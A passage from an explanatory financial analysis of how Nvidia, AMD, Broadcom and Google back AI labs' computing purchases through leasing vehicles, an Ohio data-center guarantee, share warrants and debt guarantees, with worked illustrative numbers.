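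The lenders have a claim on the chips and the rent, but not on xAI's models or other property. If xAI stops paying, the vehicle can demand the overdue rent and take back the chips, then sell them or lease them to somebody else. SpaceX's wealth does not directly protect the lenders unless SpaceX has guaranteed the lease. Recovering the chips would also be awkward because they are in a building that xAI controls, whereas CoreWeave's lenders could hire another operator to keep the servers running where they are.

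The dispute over how long chips last matters more here than in CoreWeave's loan for Meta. Suppose the vehicle spends the full $20 billion on chips and borrows $12.5 billion at an assumed 10% interest, repaid in five equal yearly payments of $3.3 billion. The table compares the remaining debt with the chips' value, assuming that value falls by the same amount each year.

| $ billion | Debt still owed | Chips' value, six-year life | Chips' value, three-year life |
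|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| After 1 year | 10.5 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| After 2 years | 8.2 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| After 3 years | 5.7 | 10.0 | 0 |
| After 4 years | 3.0 | 6.7 | 0 |

If the chips have a useful life of six years, lenders could recover the full debt at any point by selling them. If it is three years, the debt exceeds the chips' value by the end of the second year, and lenders then depend on xAI's rent to be repaid in full.

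The rent also has to repay the shareholders. If the chips are worthless after five years, returning the shareholders' $7.5 billion adds $1.5 billion a year, bringing the annual rent to $4.8 billion before any profit. xAI would get the use of a $20 billion cluster for about a quarter of its price in the first year, but would pay well over $20 billion in total. Nvidia ranks equally with the other shareholders, so it would lose its investment before the lenders lost money, though by then the vehicle would already have paid it for the chips.

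## Nvidia's investment in OpenAI and its guarantee of an Ohio data center

Nvidia's support for OpenAI is many times larger than its support for CoreWeave and xAI. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but in early 2026 it bought $30 billion of shares instead. On August 17, 2026, it guaranteed up to $105 billion in connection with a data center that OpenAI will rent in Ohio.

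### From a letter of intent to a share purchase

Under the 2025 letter, OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, a plan that Quiver Quantitative lists among the highlights of Nvidia's results that autumn. Nvidia would invest in stages as each gigawatt came into use, and the full $100 billion would average $10 billion per gigawatt. *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, the Nvidia essay that accompanied the Ohio deal, values the equipment for 4.25 gigawatts at $150 billion to $200 billion, or about $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. At those values, Nvidia would have given OpenAI between a fifth and just over a quarter of the price of the equipment in exchange for shares.

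The plan had drawbacks for both companies. OpenAI would get the money only after it had found sites, buildings and power. Nvidia would invest so closely in line with its own sales that critics could call the investment a discount. The letter was not binding, and Nvidia warned investors in November 2025 that the companies might never sign a final contract. By January 2026, the press had reported that the talks had stalled.

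In February Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI shares, without requiring OpenAI to install a gigawatt of chips first. Amazon and the Japanese investment group SoftBank invested in the same funding round, which closed in March. The round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so Nvidia's money bought about 3.5% of the company. Huang said in March that Nvidia would probably not invest the full $100 billion, because OpenAI planned to list its shares on the stock market.

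The share purchase did little to secure sites. Meta's campuses cost $13 billion to $14 billion per gigawatt before chips. At that rate, buildings for 4.25 gigawatts would cost $55 billion to $60 billion, about twice what Nvidia had invested in OpenAI, which also had other bills to pay. In its essay, Nvidia argues that AI labs grow faster than their "long-term credit profiles can support", so they struggle to sign decades-long contracts for land and power. A guarantee addresses that problem directly and costs Nvidia no cash unless the tenant defaults. Nvidia kept its OpenAI shares when it added the guarantee.

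### The Ohio deal

On August 17, Nvidia (2026) announced that SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank, would build, own and operate the data center at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. The full campus would supply 8 gigawatts to computing equipment, and Nvidia's guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts.

| | Contributes | Receives |
|---|---|---|
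| SB Energy | Builds, owns and runs the campus | Rent for 20 years |
| OpenAI | Pays rent and power costs as buildings open | Up to 8 gigawatts of capacity |
| Nvidia | Guarantees up to $105 billion and buys $1.5 billion of SB Energy's shares | Exclusive right to supply the site's AI chips, and a stake in its owner |

OpenAI also owns part of SB Energy. It and SoftBank invested $1 billion in the company some months before Nvidia's investment, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026). Nvidia will own shares in both the landlord, SB Energy, and the tenant, OpenAI, while guaranteeing OpenAI's side of the deal and selling it the chips.

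The guarantee is smaller than the one Nvidia first considered. In late July, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) relayed a report that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion. The planned sum had fallen below $120 billion by the weekend before the signing, according to Dina's *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), citing other press reports, attributes the cut to Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief.

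Most of the cut came from covering less of the site. The $250 billion applied to the whole campus, and 4.25 of 8 gigawatts would be:

$250 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ $133 billion

The remaining drop, from $133 billion to $105 billion, is about a fifth. Nvidia can also choose to support the other 3.75 gigawatts later. At the same rate per gigawatt, that would add about $93 billion and bring the ceiling to nearly $200 billion.

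Nothing on the site is running yet. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely from existing grid infrastructure, and expects construction of the whole campus to last until 2032. OpenAI starts paying only when completed capacity is ready to lease. The later phases need new gas power plants, transmission lines, permits and financing. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings*, the US government will own the gas plant, and Japan will finance it under a trade deal. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (2026), the parties had not signed the government funding agreement for the power plants as of December 5.

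### When Nvidia would have to pay

Nvidia's filing of August 17 describes a set of residual value guarantees. Meta gave one at Hyperion for buildings it rents itself, but Nvidia has given them for buildings that another company rents. A payment requires several events in order:

1. SB Energy finishes a building and OpenAI's lease on it begins. Until then, the guarantee for that building has no effect.
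2. OpenAI stops paying or becomes insolvent.
3. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same price. If it can't, it tries to sell.
4. Nvidia pays the difference between the building's guaranteed minimum value and what the new lease or the sale brings in. Its payments for all the buildings together cannot exceed $105 billion.
5. OpenAI must reimburse Nvidia for everything it has paid.

Nvidia can take over the lease, require SB Energy to look for another tenant, start a sale or let the lease end. It can also put off the decision for up to a year if it covers the project's costs in the meantime. If Nvidia expected demand to recover, it might prefer to wait, or to take over the lease and find its own tenant, rather than pay the shortfall from a hurried sale.

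Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI leases one building for $1 billion a year, and Nvidia guarantees a minimum value that starts at $10 billion and falls as OpenAI pays rent. In this example, the guaranteed value is $8 billion after five years, when OpenAI becomes insolvent, and its creditors eventually receive 20 cents on the dollar.

| $ billion | Value SB Energy recovers | Nvidia pays | Nvidia's loss after OpenAI's partial repayment |
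|---|---|---|---|
| New tenant at the same rent | 8 or more | 0 | 0 |
| New tenant at a much lower rent | 6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| No tenant, sale at a low price | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Nobody wants the building | 0 | 8 | 6.4 |

The Next Web points out that a claim on an insolvent OpenAI is worth little. The reimbursement clause matters more if OpenAI is short of cash but still has valuable assets, or if it wants to leave a building it no longer needs. In that case, it would still have to reimburse Nvidia.

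The guarantee on a building ends when the 20-year lease does, or sooner if OpenAI terminates the lease on its own terms or earns a satisfactory credit rating. *NVIDIA, the Circle Draws In* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists nine events that release Nvidia, three of which depend on a rating. The rating levels are redacted in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell what rating OpenAI would need.

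### Is it a guarantee of OpenAI's rent?

Some press accounts describe the deal as a promise to cover OpenAI's rent. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026), for example, refers to up to $105 billion in "conditional lease and power payment obligations". A reader could easily conclude that Nvidia would cover any payment OpenAI misses, and that the landlord will collect the full rent whatever happens.

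In the illustration, OpenAI still owes $15 billion of rent over 15 years when it fails, which is worth $10 billion today at a discount rate of about 5.6%. If a new tenant pays $600 million a year, a guarantor of the whole rent would owe SB Energy the other $400 million every year, worth about $4 billion today. Nvidia would owe $2 billion under its guarantee. A rent guarantor would also have to start paying at the first missed payment, without waiting for SB Energy to look for a tenant or a buyer.

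The Next Web's headline goes slightly too far in the other direction. Nvidia (2026) describes the guarantees in its report for the quarter to July as limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments", and the company's essay lists a residual value commitment alongside those portions. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* also mentions power and transmission costs. So the guaranteed value seems to depend partly on what OpenAI has agreed to pay, not only on what a buyer would pay for the buildings.

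The ceiling fits that reading, since it is about $25 billion per gigawatt, nearly twice what Meta's campuses cost to build. The comparison is rough because companies measure a site's gigawatts in different ways, but construction costs are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### What the guarantee buys

OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, and SB Energy needs lenders who will wait up to 20 years to be repaid. Lenders know how to value land, buildings and a grid connection, according to Futurum's *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center*. The risk that the tenant fails is harder to value, and Nvidia has taken on much of it. S&P rates Nvidia AA, and Nvidia sold 30-year notes at 5.625% in June 2026.

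The effect on borrowing could be large. CoreWeave paid about 9% for a five-year loan backed by OpenAI's contract. Suppose Nvidia's guarantee brings SB Energy's rate down to 7%, which is higher than Nvidia's own because the guarantee covers only part of the payments. Yearly payments of $1 billion would then support the following loans:

| Loan | Rate | Amount, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, OpenAI's credit alone | 9% | 3.9 |
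| 20 years, OpenAI's credit alone | 9% | 9.1 |
| 20 years, with Nvidia's guarantee | 7% | 10.6 |

The lower rate adds about a sixth to the loan. The longer term adds far more, and lenders might refuse to give OpenAI a 20-year term at any reasonable rate. Nvidia's support may therefore matter mainly because it makes a long loan possible. The guarantee doesn't remove the lenders' risk during construction, since it takes effect only when a building is finished and leased.

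The guarantee gives OpenAI access to a very large site that it could not secure on its own credit. The site's 4.25 gigawatts are almost as much as the 4.5 gigawatts in OpenAI's reported contract with Oracle. But OpenAI signs the 20-year Ohio lease itself, so it has taken on the kind of long commitment that Oracle bears in Texas.

### Who pays for the chips?

The guarantee covers land, power and buildings. Nvidia estimates that one generation of equipment for the first 4.25 gigawatts would cost $150 billion to $200 billion, well above the ceiling on the guarantee. OpenAI would need to replace the equipment several times during the lease, and Nvidia describes those upgrades in its essay as the main attraction of the site.

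Neither Nvidia nor OpenAI has announced who will buy the chips. OpenAI plans to fund its commitments at the site from revenue and from capital raised from investors. On the terms of CoreWeave's August 2026 loan, which covered 70% of the price of the chips, a purchase of $175 billion would need:

- $52.5 billion upfront, more than Nvidia's whole investment in OpenAI
- a five-year loan of $122.5 billion, which at 9% would cost about $31 billion a year

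The loan payments would take up roughly half of OpenAI's current revenue, and OpenAI also has commitments to Oracle and Microsoft. The buildings will open in phases, which spreads the cost over several years and gives revenue time to grow.

Outside investors could own the chips and lease them to OpenAI, as the Valor vehicle does for xAI. Nvidia hopes to attract such investors through its $500 billion financing plan. In its results for the July quarter, it described the plan as still subject to final agreements. According to press reports collected by Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia offered to support the chips' residual value by up to 25% of each deal, but lenders wanted more protection. They had closed no loans by mid-November, and the first might not come until 2027.

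Investors are more willing to fund chips for a tenant with a strong credit rating. SpaceX, which all three major agencies rate investment grade, arranged a chip lease worth up to $51.3 billion with some of the same firms in the autumn. It supplied 15% of the money itself, and the lenders relied mainly on its credit. OpenAI could borrow on similar terms if it earned a similar rating, and it would then no longer need Nvidia's guarantee. Otherwise it may have to ask Nvidia for more help, and Nvidia would be supporting the purchase of its own chips as well as the buildings that house them.

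### How much Nvidia has promised

As of October 25, 2026, Nvidia had guaranteed up to $118 billion in total, up from $108.5 billion three months earlier (International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026)). The total includes $105 billion for the Ohio campus, $9.5 billion for a new commitment, and $3.5 billion for neoclouds' data center leases. Nvidia had made no payments under the guarantees by that date, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

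Nvidia's exposure on the Ohio campus is zero today because no lease has begun. It will grow as SB Energy completes nine phases, the first in Nvidia's fiscal 2029 (early 2028 to early 2029), then shrink as OpenAI pays rent. Nvidia could owe the full $105 billion only if OpenAI failed when the exposure was near its peak and the buildings brought in far less than their guaranteed value.

Cape Fear Advisors reports that, because of the Ohio guarantee, S&P will add $4.2 billion to its measure of Nvidia's debt in fiscal 2029, and about $37.7 billion by fiscal 2032. These sums are the gap between the guaranteed values and S&P's estimate of what the buildings will be worth. S&P added nothing to Meta's debt for the Hyperion guarantee, but it evidently expects the Ohio buildings to be worth less than Nvidia has guaranteed.

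Nvidia can afford a loss of that size. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the three months to October, so five months of profit at that rate would cover the whole ceiling. Profits would probably be much lower in any slump severe enough to ruin OpenAI, and Nvidia has made several other promises that would fall due at the same time. Cape Fear Advisors compares them across the two quarters:

| $ billion | July 26, 2026 | October 25, 2026 |
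|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on guarantees | 108.5 | 118.0 |
| Computing capacity to buy from neoclouds if other customers do not | 36 | 32 |
| Promised investments in other companies | 25 | 20 |
| Data center leases and cloud services in Nvidia's own name | 74 | 102 |
| Bills that customers have yet to pay | 63.1 | 81.0 |

The promised investments fell partly because Nvidia paid out $15.4 billion of them. The promises to neoclouds include its agreement with CoreWeave. Leases in Nvidia's own name grew the most in dollar terms, and they can be riskier than a guarantee. In July they included $20 billion of 15-year leases that Nvidia expected to pass on to other companies. If no company takes them over, Nvidia owes the rent from the first month, whereas it would owe money on a guarantee only if the customer defaulted.

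Nvidia also places large orders with its own suppliers. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in October. In July, its commitments for memory and manufacturing for future chips were $279 billion, up from $119 billion three months earlier. If customers canceled their plans, Nvidia could face payments on their buildings while still having to pay for parts for chips they no longer wanted.

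### Is Nvidia buying its own sales?

Critics say Nvidia is creating demand for its chips with its own money and credit, as telecom equipment makers did before the crash of 2001. Hong (2026) describes worries about artificial demand in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*. The Next Web reports that the price of insurance against an Nvidia default reached a record in July. Tunguz, an investor, calculates on his blog that Nvidia held $101 billion of shares in its own customers by the summer. He also found that customers were taking an average of 60 days to pay Nvidia, up from 45. Based on October's figures, the average was about 64 days.

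In its essay, Nvidia rejects the label of circular financing because "OpenAI will pay the lease". OpenAI will pay the rent, but it says that it will rely partly on capital from investors, and Nvidia is one of the largest of them.

Nvidia's better argument is that good sites are scarce. AI labs can't get enough computing power, and new data centers face long waits for electricity and growing local opposition. By The Next Web's count, more than 500 US jurisdictions ban or restrict new data centers. A campus with a power supply would appeal to many tenants, and Nvidia's chips run almost any AI model, so Nvidia could find another customer if OpenAI left. Kress made the same case to analysts in August, calling Nvidia's platform "fungible and durable" (Fortune (2026)).

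This argument is persuasive if OpenAI loses business to a competitor, because the competitor would need the capacity. As with Meta's guarantee at Hyperion, it is much weaker if demand for AI computing falls generally. S&P's valuation suggests that Nvidia has promised more than the scarcity of the site alone would justify.

Nor does the guarantee show that Nvidia is confident in OpenAI. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of making its products. One generation of chips for the site would bring in:

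0.75 × $150 billion to $200 billion ≈ $113 billion to $150 billion

Even if Nvidia later had to pay the full $105 billion, it would come out ahead on that first sale. This calculation overstates Nvidia's gain from the deal, because Nvidia could sell many of the same chips elsewhere while they are in short supply, and because it ignores operating costs and tax. But it shows that Nvidia could reasonably sign such a guarantee even if it thought OpenAI had a fair chance of failing. The exclusivity also suggests that Nvidia signed partly to secure chip sales, since a company that only wanted to relieve a shortage of sites would have less reason to keep out rival chips.

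The charge that demand for Nvidia's chips is mostly artificial goes too far. Kress estimated that the main AI labs would contribute about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes, and she told analysts in August that they would make up about a quarter of its business the following year. Most of the rest comes from customers that Nvidia's essay describes as able to secure sites on their own, though some of them, including Oracle, buy chips to serve the labs. Nvidia would therefore still have substantial sales without the customers it supports, but its growth depends increasingly on companies that can't yet pay for their computing power without help.

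Kress has since promised more caution, telling analysts in November that Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies it would help. Technopolis News reports that she also said the Ohio guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. Cape Fear Advisors describes similar conditions for Nvidia's support of neoclouds. These conditions protect Nvidia from paying for half-finished projects and mean that it takes on the risk only where a customer is already buying its chips.

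Danni Hewson, an analyst at the investment firm AJ Bell, thinks some circular financing was inevitable with so few companies in the field. She says in a Reuters report carried by Euronext that the biggest test is whether the investments earn decent returns. That test can't begin in Ohio before 2028, and the lease runs for 20 years after each building opens. Today's shortage of computing power is good evidence that OpenAI could use the first 800 megawatts now, but much weaker evidence that it will still want 4.25 gigawatts, and be able to pay for them, in the 2040s.

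## AMD's share warrants for OpenAI

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, also uses shares to support its sales to OpenAI. Nvidia paid cash for shares in OpenAI, while AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire shares in AMD almost for free. OpenAI earns that right in stages, as it buys chips and as AMD's share price rises.

### The terms

On October 5, 2025, AMD and OpenAI signed an agreement for OpenAI to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's Instinct chips. The same day, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), AMD issued OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at $0.01 each. Buying all the shares would cost OpenAI $1.6 million.

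OpenAI has promised to buy only the first of the six announced gigawatts, and the warrant gives it a reason to buy the other five. The contract describes the warrant as a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign.

The shares come in portions, or tranches. OpenAI receives a tranche only after several steps:

1. AMD delivers enough chips. The first tranche vests, meaning that OpenAI has earned it, after delivery of the first gigawatt. The full 160 million shares require purchases of 6 gigawatts.
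2. AMD's share price reaches the target for that tranche. The targets rise to $600 for the last one, and the stock must also pass separate performance tests.
3. OpenAI meets further technical and commercial conditions.
4. OpenAI pays one cent a share, or gives up a few of the shares instead.

AMD redacted the vesting schedule in the published contract, so outsiders don't know the size of each tranche or the earlier price targets. On October 5, 2030, OpenAI loses any shares for which it has not met all the conditions.

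Purchases by approved third parties count towards the milestones. A cloud company could therefore buy the chips and rent them to OpenAI, and OpenAI would still collect the shares. This suits OpenAI, which rents most of its computing power.

### What the shares are worth

If AMD's shares reach $600 and OpenAI buys all 6 gigawatts, the warrant is worth:

160 million × $600 = $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt

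In *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock*, Scott (2026) valued the same 160 million shares at $72.6 billion on November 24, 2026. That implies about $454 a share and $12.1 billion per gigawatt. According to AMD (2026), the shares closed at $143.81 in June 2025, a few months before the deal, so 160 million of them would have been worth $23 billion. Their value has since tripled under the same terms.

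OpenAI could not collect $72.6 billion at today's price, because the last tranche vests only if AMD's shares reach $600. The table shows how much the price targets could matter. It assumes that OpenAI has bought all 6 gigawatts and that the warrant has six equal tranches, with invented price targets that rise in $100 steps from $100 to $600.

| AMD share price | Value of all 160 million shares, $ billion | Value of tranches that would vest, $ billion |
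|---|---|---|
| $600 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| $454 | 72.6 | 48.4 |
| $300 | 48.0 | 24.0 |
| $150 | 24.0 | 4.0 |

If the tranches were six equal sizes, the first would cover 26.7 million shares, worth $12.1 billion at today's price of $454 and $16 billion at $600. AMD may have made the first tranche smaller to reward later purchases. At half that size, it would be worth about $6 billion today.

The discount is large, though its size depends on what OpenAI pays for the chips. In November 2025 AMD told analysts that the partnership could bring in well over $100 billion of revenue, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. If OpenAI paid exactly $100 billion, a warrant worth $72.6 billion would amount to a 73% discount. At Nvidia's estimate of $35 billion to $47 billion of equipment per gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost $210 billion to $280 billion, and the discount would be 26% to 35%. The actual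 discount is probably between these estimates, since AMD expected more than $100 billion but may charge less than Nvidia.

### A price cut that shareholders pay for

AMD receives the full price of its chips in cash. Its shareholders bear the cost of the discount, because they end up owning a smaller part of the company. AMD had 1,632 million shares outstanding in June 2026. At $454 each, the company was worth about $741 billion. If it issued 160 million more shares for almost nothing, the value per share would fall to:

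$741 billion ÷ 1,792 million ≈ $413

Each existing share would lose about $41, or 9% of its value. Investors have known about the warrant for a year, so the market price probably already reflects part of that loss. AMD could undo the dilution by buying back 160 million shares, but that would cost $72.6 billion, and its buyback program had $9.2 billion left in June.

AMD's shareholders gain before the warrants dilute their holdings, because the final tranche vests only if the share price reaches more than four times its June 2025 level. Whether AMD struck a good bargain depends on how much of that rise the OpenAI deal caused. In October 2025 AMD was far behind Nvidia in AI chips, and a large order from OpenAI may have persuaded other buyers to follow. By November 2026 AMD was telling analysts that demand exceeded supply, so it could perhaps have sold many of the same chips without a discount.

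AMD keeps about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs. At that margin, it would have to sell the 6 gigawatts of chips for about $175 billion, or $29 billion per gigawatt, for its gross profit to match a $96 billion warrant.

### How the warrant appears in AMD's accounts

Under US accounting rules, a company that gives shares to a customer generally subtracts their value from the revenue it earns from that customer. The amount subtracted depends on their value on the grant date, and later changes in value appear elsewhere in the income statement. AMD and OpenAI also agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes.

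Suppose AMD's accountants valued a tranche of 20 million shares at $150 each when AMD issued the warrant, and the share price is $454 when the tranche vests. AMD would subtract the original $3 billion value from revenue as OpenAI bought the chips, and would report the $6.1 billion increase as a separate loss. A rising share price would therefore reduce AMD's reported profit, although AMD would pay no cash.

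AMD said in its report for the quarter to June 2026 that it would record the warrant as a liability until the warrant met the conditions for counting as equity. It must revalue such a liability every quarter. The warrant had not affected AMD's accounts up to that point. In November, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a report on AMD's earnings call, customers' warrants led to a large non-cash adjustment. The adjustment affects profit under standard accounting rules, but not free cash flow or the adjusted earnings that AMD highlights to investors.

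Adjusted earnings therefore leave out part of a real cost to shareholders, as did AMD's diluted earnings per share for the June quarter. Diluted earnings are meant to allow for shares that a company may have to issue, but the only extra shares in AMD's figure of $1.38 came from employee plans. Adding the 160 million shares for OpenAI, and the same number that AMD has promised to Meta, would have reduced the figure to about $1.16.

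### From shares to chips

Once OpenAI exercises part of the warrant, it can sell the shares on the stock market. If OpenAI asks, AMD must register large sales with the US regulator, including up to three offerings managed by banks. A tranche of 26.7 million shares would be about 1.6% of AMD's stock, so OpenAI might have to sell gradually to avoid pushing down the price.

Borrowing against the shares would let OpenAI keep any later gain. If a bank lent half their value, a $12.1 billion tranche would raise about $6 billion. If the share price fell, the bank could demand more collateral or sell the shares. Unearned shares would be much harder to borrow against, because OpenAI generally needs AMD's consent to transfer the warrant outside its own group.

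The money also arrives too late to help pay for the first gigawatt, because OpenAI, or a cloud company working for it, has to pay for that gigawatt before any shares vest. The warrant can help pay for the second gigawatt.

It could help a lot at that stage. In CoreWeave's August 2026 loan, lenders covered 70% of the price of the chips. On those terms, $12.1 billion would be enough for the down payment on:

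$12.1 billion ÷ 0.3 ≈ $40 billion of equipment

That is about one gigawatt by Nvidia's estimate. Each gigawatt could in principle provide the down payment for the next, if AMD's share price held up and lenders trusted OpenAI to repay the rest.

### When the help shrinks

The arrangement is circular because OpenAI's orders support AMD's share price, and the share price determines how much OpenAI gets back. A high share price lets OpenAI buy more chips, which increases AMD's revenue. If OpenAI cut its orders, investors would probably expect less revenue from AMD, and its shares would fall. OpenAI would then miss purchase milestones and possibly price targets, and the shares it received would be worth less.

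AMD's shares fell almost 9% in after-hours trading in August 2026 because investors were concerned about its reliance on a few customers, according to *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Beats On Revenue And Earnings* (Prior, 2026). At $454 a share, a 9% fall would reduce the value of OpenAI's full warrant by about $6.5 billion.

Like Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio, AMD's support would be more reliable if only OpenAI were in trouble than if demand for AI fell generally. In either case, OpenAI would keep any shares it had already received and could sell them to raise cash.

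Under the warrant, AMD neither lends OpenAI money nor guarantees its debts. If OpenAI failed before completing the first gigawatt, AMD would owe it no shares. AMD's exposure comes from preparing to supply chips that OpenAI has not yet committed to buy. In June AMD had $30.3 billion of unconditional commitments for items such as wafers, components and cloud capacity. Its inventory rose from $8.5 billion in June to $11.5 billion three months later. The commitments and inventory serve all AMD's customers, but if OpenAI suddenly cut its purchases, AMD would have to look for other buyers.

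AMD does guarantee debts for some other customers. As of June, it had guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of data center rent for partners it did not name, on leases of up to 15 years. It sometimes receives warrants from a partner in return, whereas in the OpenAI deal AMD issued the warrants.

### Deliveries so far

No shares had vested by June 27, 2026. The first gigawatt uses AMD's MI450 series of chips, which AMD sells in a rack-sized system called Helios. The system was in full production in July, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). 东方财富网 reports that by the November call, AMD had begun volume shipments and customers including OpenAI had their first Helios racks running. AMD expected deployments to increase sharply in the fourth quarter.

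AMD almost certainly will not finish delivering OpenAI's first gigawatt in 2026. If 6 gigawatts bring in at least $100 billion, one gigawatt brings in about $17 billion on average. AMD forecasts about $17 billion in fourth-quarter revenue for the whole company, including its PC and server processors. So the first tranche probably won't vest until 2027. That would leave OpenAI less than four years to buy the other 5 gigawatts.

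OpenAI will get some of its AMD capacity through other companies. TensorWave, a neocloud that uses AMD's chips, will supply it with 457 megawatts for six years, equal to about 8% of the 6 gigawatts (Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) notes that the companies have not disclosed whether this capacity counts towards the 6 gigawatts. If it does, the proportional part of the warrant would be 12.2 million shares, worth $5.5 billion at $454 each, even though OpenAI would only be renting the chips. TensorWave has 35 megawatts installed today and must grow more than twelvefold by early 2028 to reach its own target.

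### Meta's warrant and Anthropic's investment

AMD gave Meta almost the same deal in February 2026. Meta can also buy 160 million shares at one cent each if it buys the equivalent of 6 gigawatts of chips, and the final share-price target is again $600, according to AMD's filing, as published by Boardroom Alpha. The first tranche vests when AMD ships the first gigawatt, and Meta has until February 2031. In early November, Meta was still testing early systems, according to *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑* (박, 2026), which cites Reuters.

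Meta can pay for its chips from its own cash and bonds, so its warrant works mainly as a discount for a large order. This suggests that AMD designed the warrants to take business from Nvidia, and helping OpenAI raise money was at most a secondary aim. If both warrants vested in full, OpenAI and Meta would together own about 16% of AMD, worth $192 billion at $600 a share.

With Anthropic, AMD used the same method as Nvidia. In July 2026 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which will deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips (Constantin 2026, *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic*). Shipments of the first gigawatt should start in the first half of 2027. The investment comes to up to $2.5 billion per gigawatt, about a fifth of what OpenAI's warrant would be worth per gigawatt at AMD's current share price. AMD pays cash but receives a stake in Anthropic, so its shareholders lose money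 only if that stake falls in value.

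## Google's and Broadcom's credit support for Anthropic's computing power

AMD's investment of up to $5 billion is small compared with the help Anthropic gets from Google and Broadcom. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Broadcom, a semiconductor company, develops and supplies them. Both companies have used their credit to back other companies' debt, which pays for Anthropic's TPUs and the data centers that house them.

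In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to that plan, in two financings.

| | Chips | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower and owner | AI XPV Platform, a special-purpose vehicle | Five project companies, one for each site |
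| Tenant | Anthropic, for five years | Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic |
| Lenders | Funds managed by Apollo, with Blackstone and banks | Institutional investors |
| Guarantor | Broadcom, up to $29 billion | Google, with terms that vary by site |
| Debt | $34.5 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Capacity | More than 1 gigawatt | 1.43 gigawatts |
| Planned start | Mid-2026 | 2026 for the New York and Abernathy, Texas, sites |

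### The chips

The vehicle buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent pays the interest and principal. Its lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never greatly exceeds the value of the equipment that secures it. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised the investors, calls the deal the largest private financing ever, which would make it larger than Hyperion.

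The debt has three layers:

| Notes | $ billion | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 point above US government bonds | First | Yes |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | First | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds go to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom then covers whatever those lenders are still owed, up to its ceiling.

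If the vehicle borrowed the full sum at the start and repaid it in equal yearly amounts, with A1 and A2 both at 5.75%, its payments would come to about $8.2 billion a year. On these terms, if Anthropic failed after two years, the vehicle would still owe $19 billion on the A notes and $2.9 billion on the B notes. The first two prices below are what $35.3 billion of racks would be worth at that point if the chips lost value evenly over six years or three.

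| Racks sell for, $ billion | Broadcom pays | B lenders receive | Left for the vehicle's owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.5 | 0 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 11.8 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.0 | 14.0 | 0 | 0 |

The A lenders get their $19 billion in each case, so the dispute over how long chips last matters mainly to Broadcom and the B lenders. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports that the vehicle's owners have put in only about $800 million.

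Filings confirm the guarantee but not the interest rates. Cape Fear Advisors found the $29 billion cap in Broadcom's quarterly report of June 2026, although press coverage had described the exact figure as undisclosed. The report also gives the trigger and Broadcom's two remedies, and says that Broadcom's exposure grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays. It refers only to "a customer", but Broadcom (2026) named Anthropic when it announced the $35 billion deal with Apollo and Blackstone. Bloomberg reported the layers and their rates, which Quartz (2026) relayed. No filing includes an estimate of what used TPUs would sell for.

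### Why a guarantor lowers the rate

Lenders have seen Broadcom and Google keep their commitments over many years, including bad ones, and both companies have many sources of cash. Anthropic has grown very quickly, but lenders have little evidence of how it would cope with a recession or with losing its customers to a rival.

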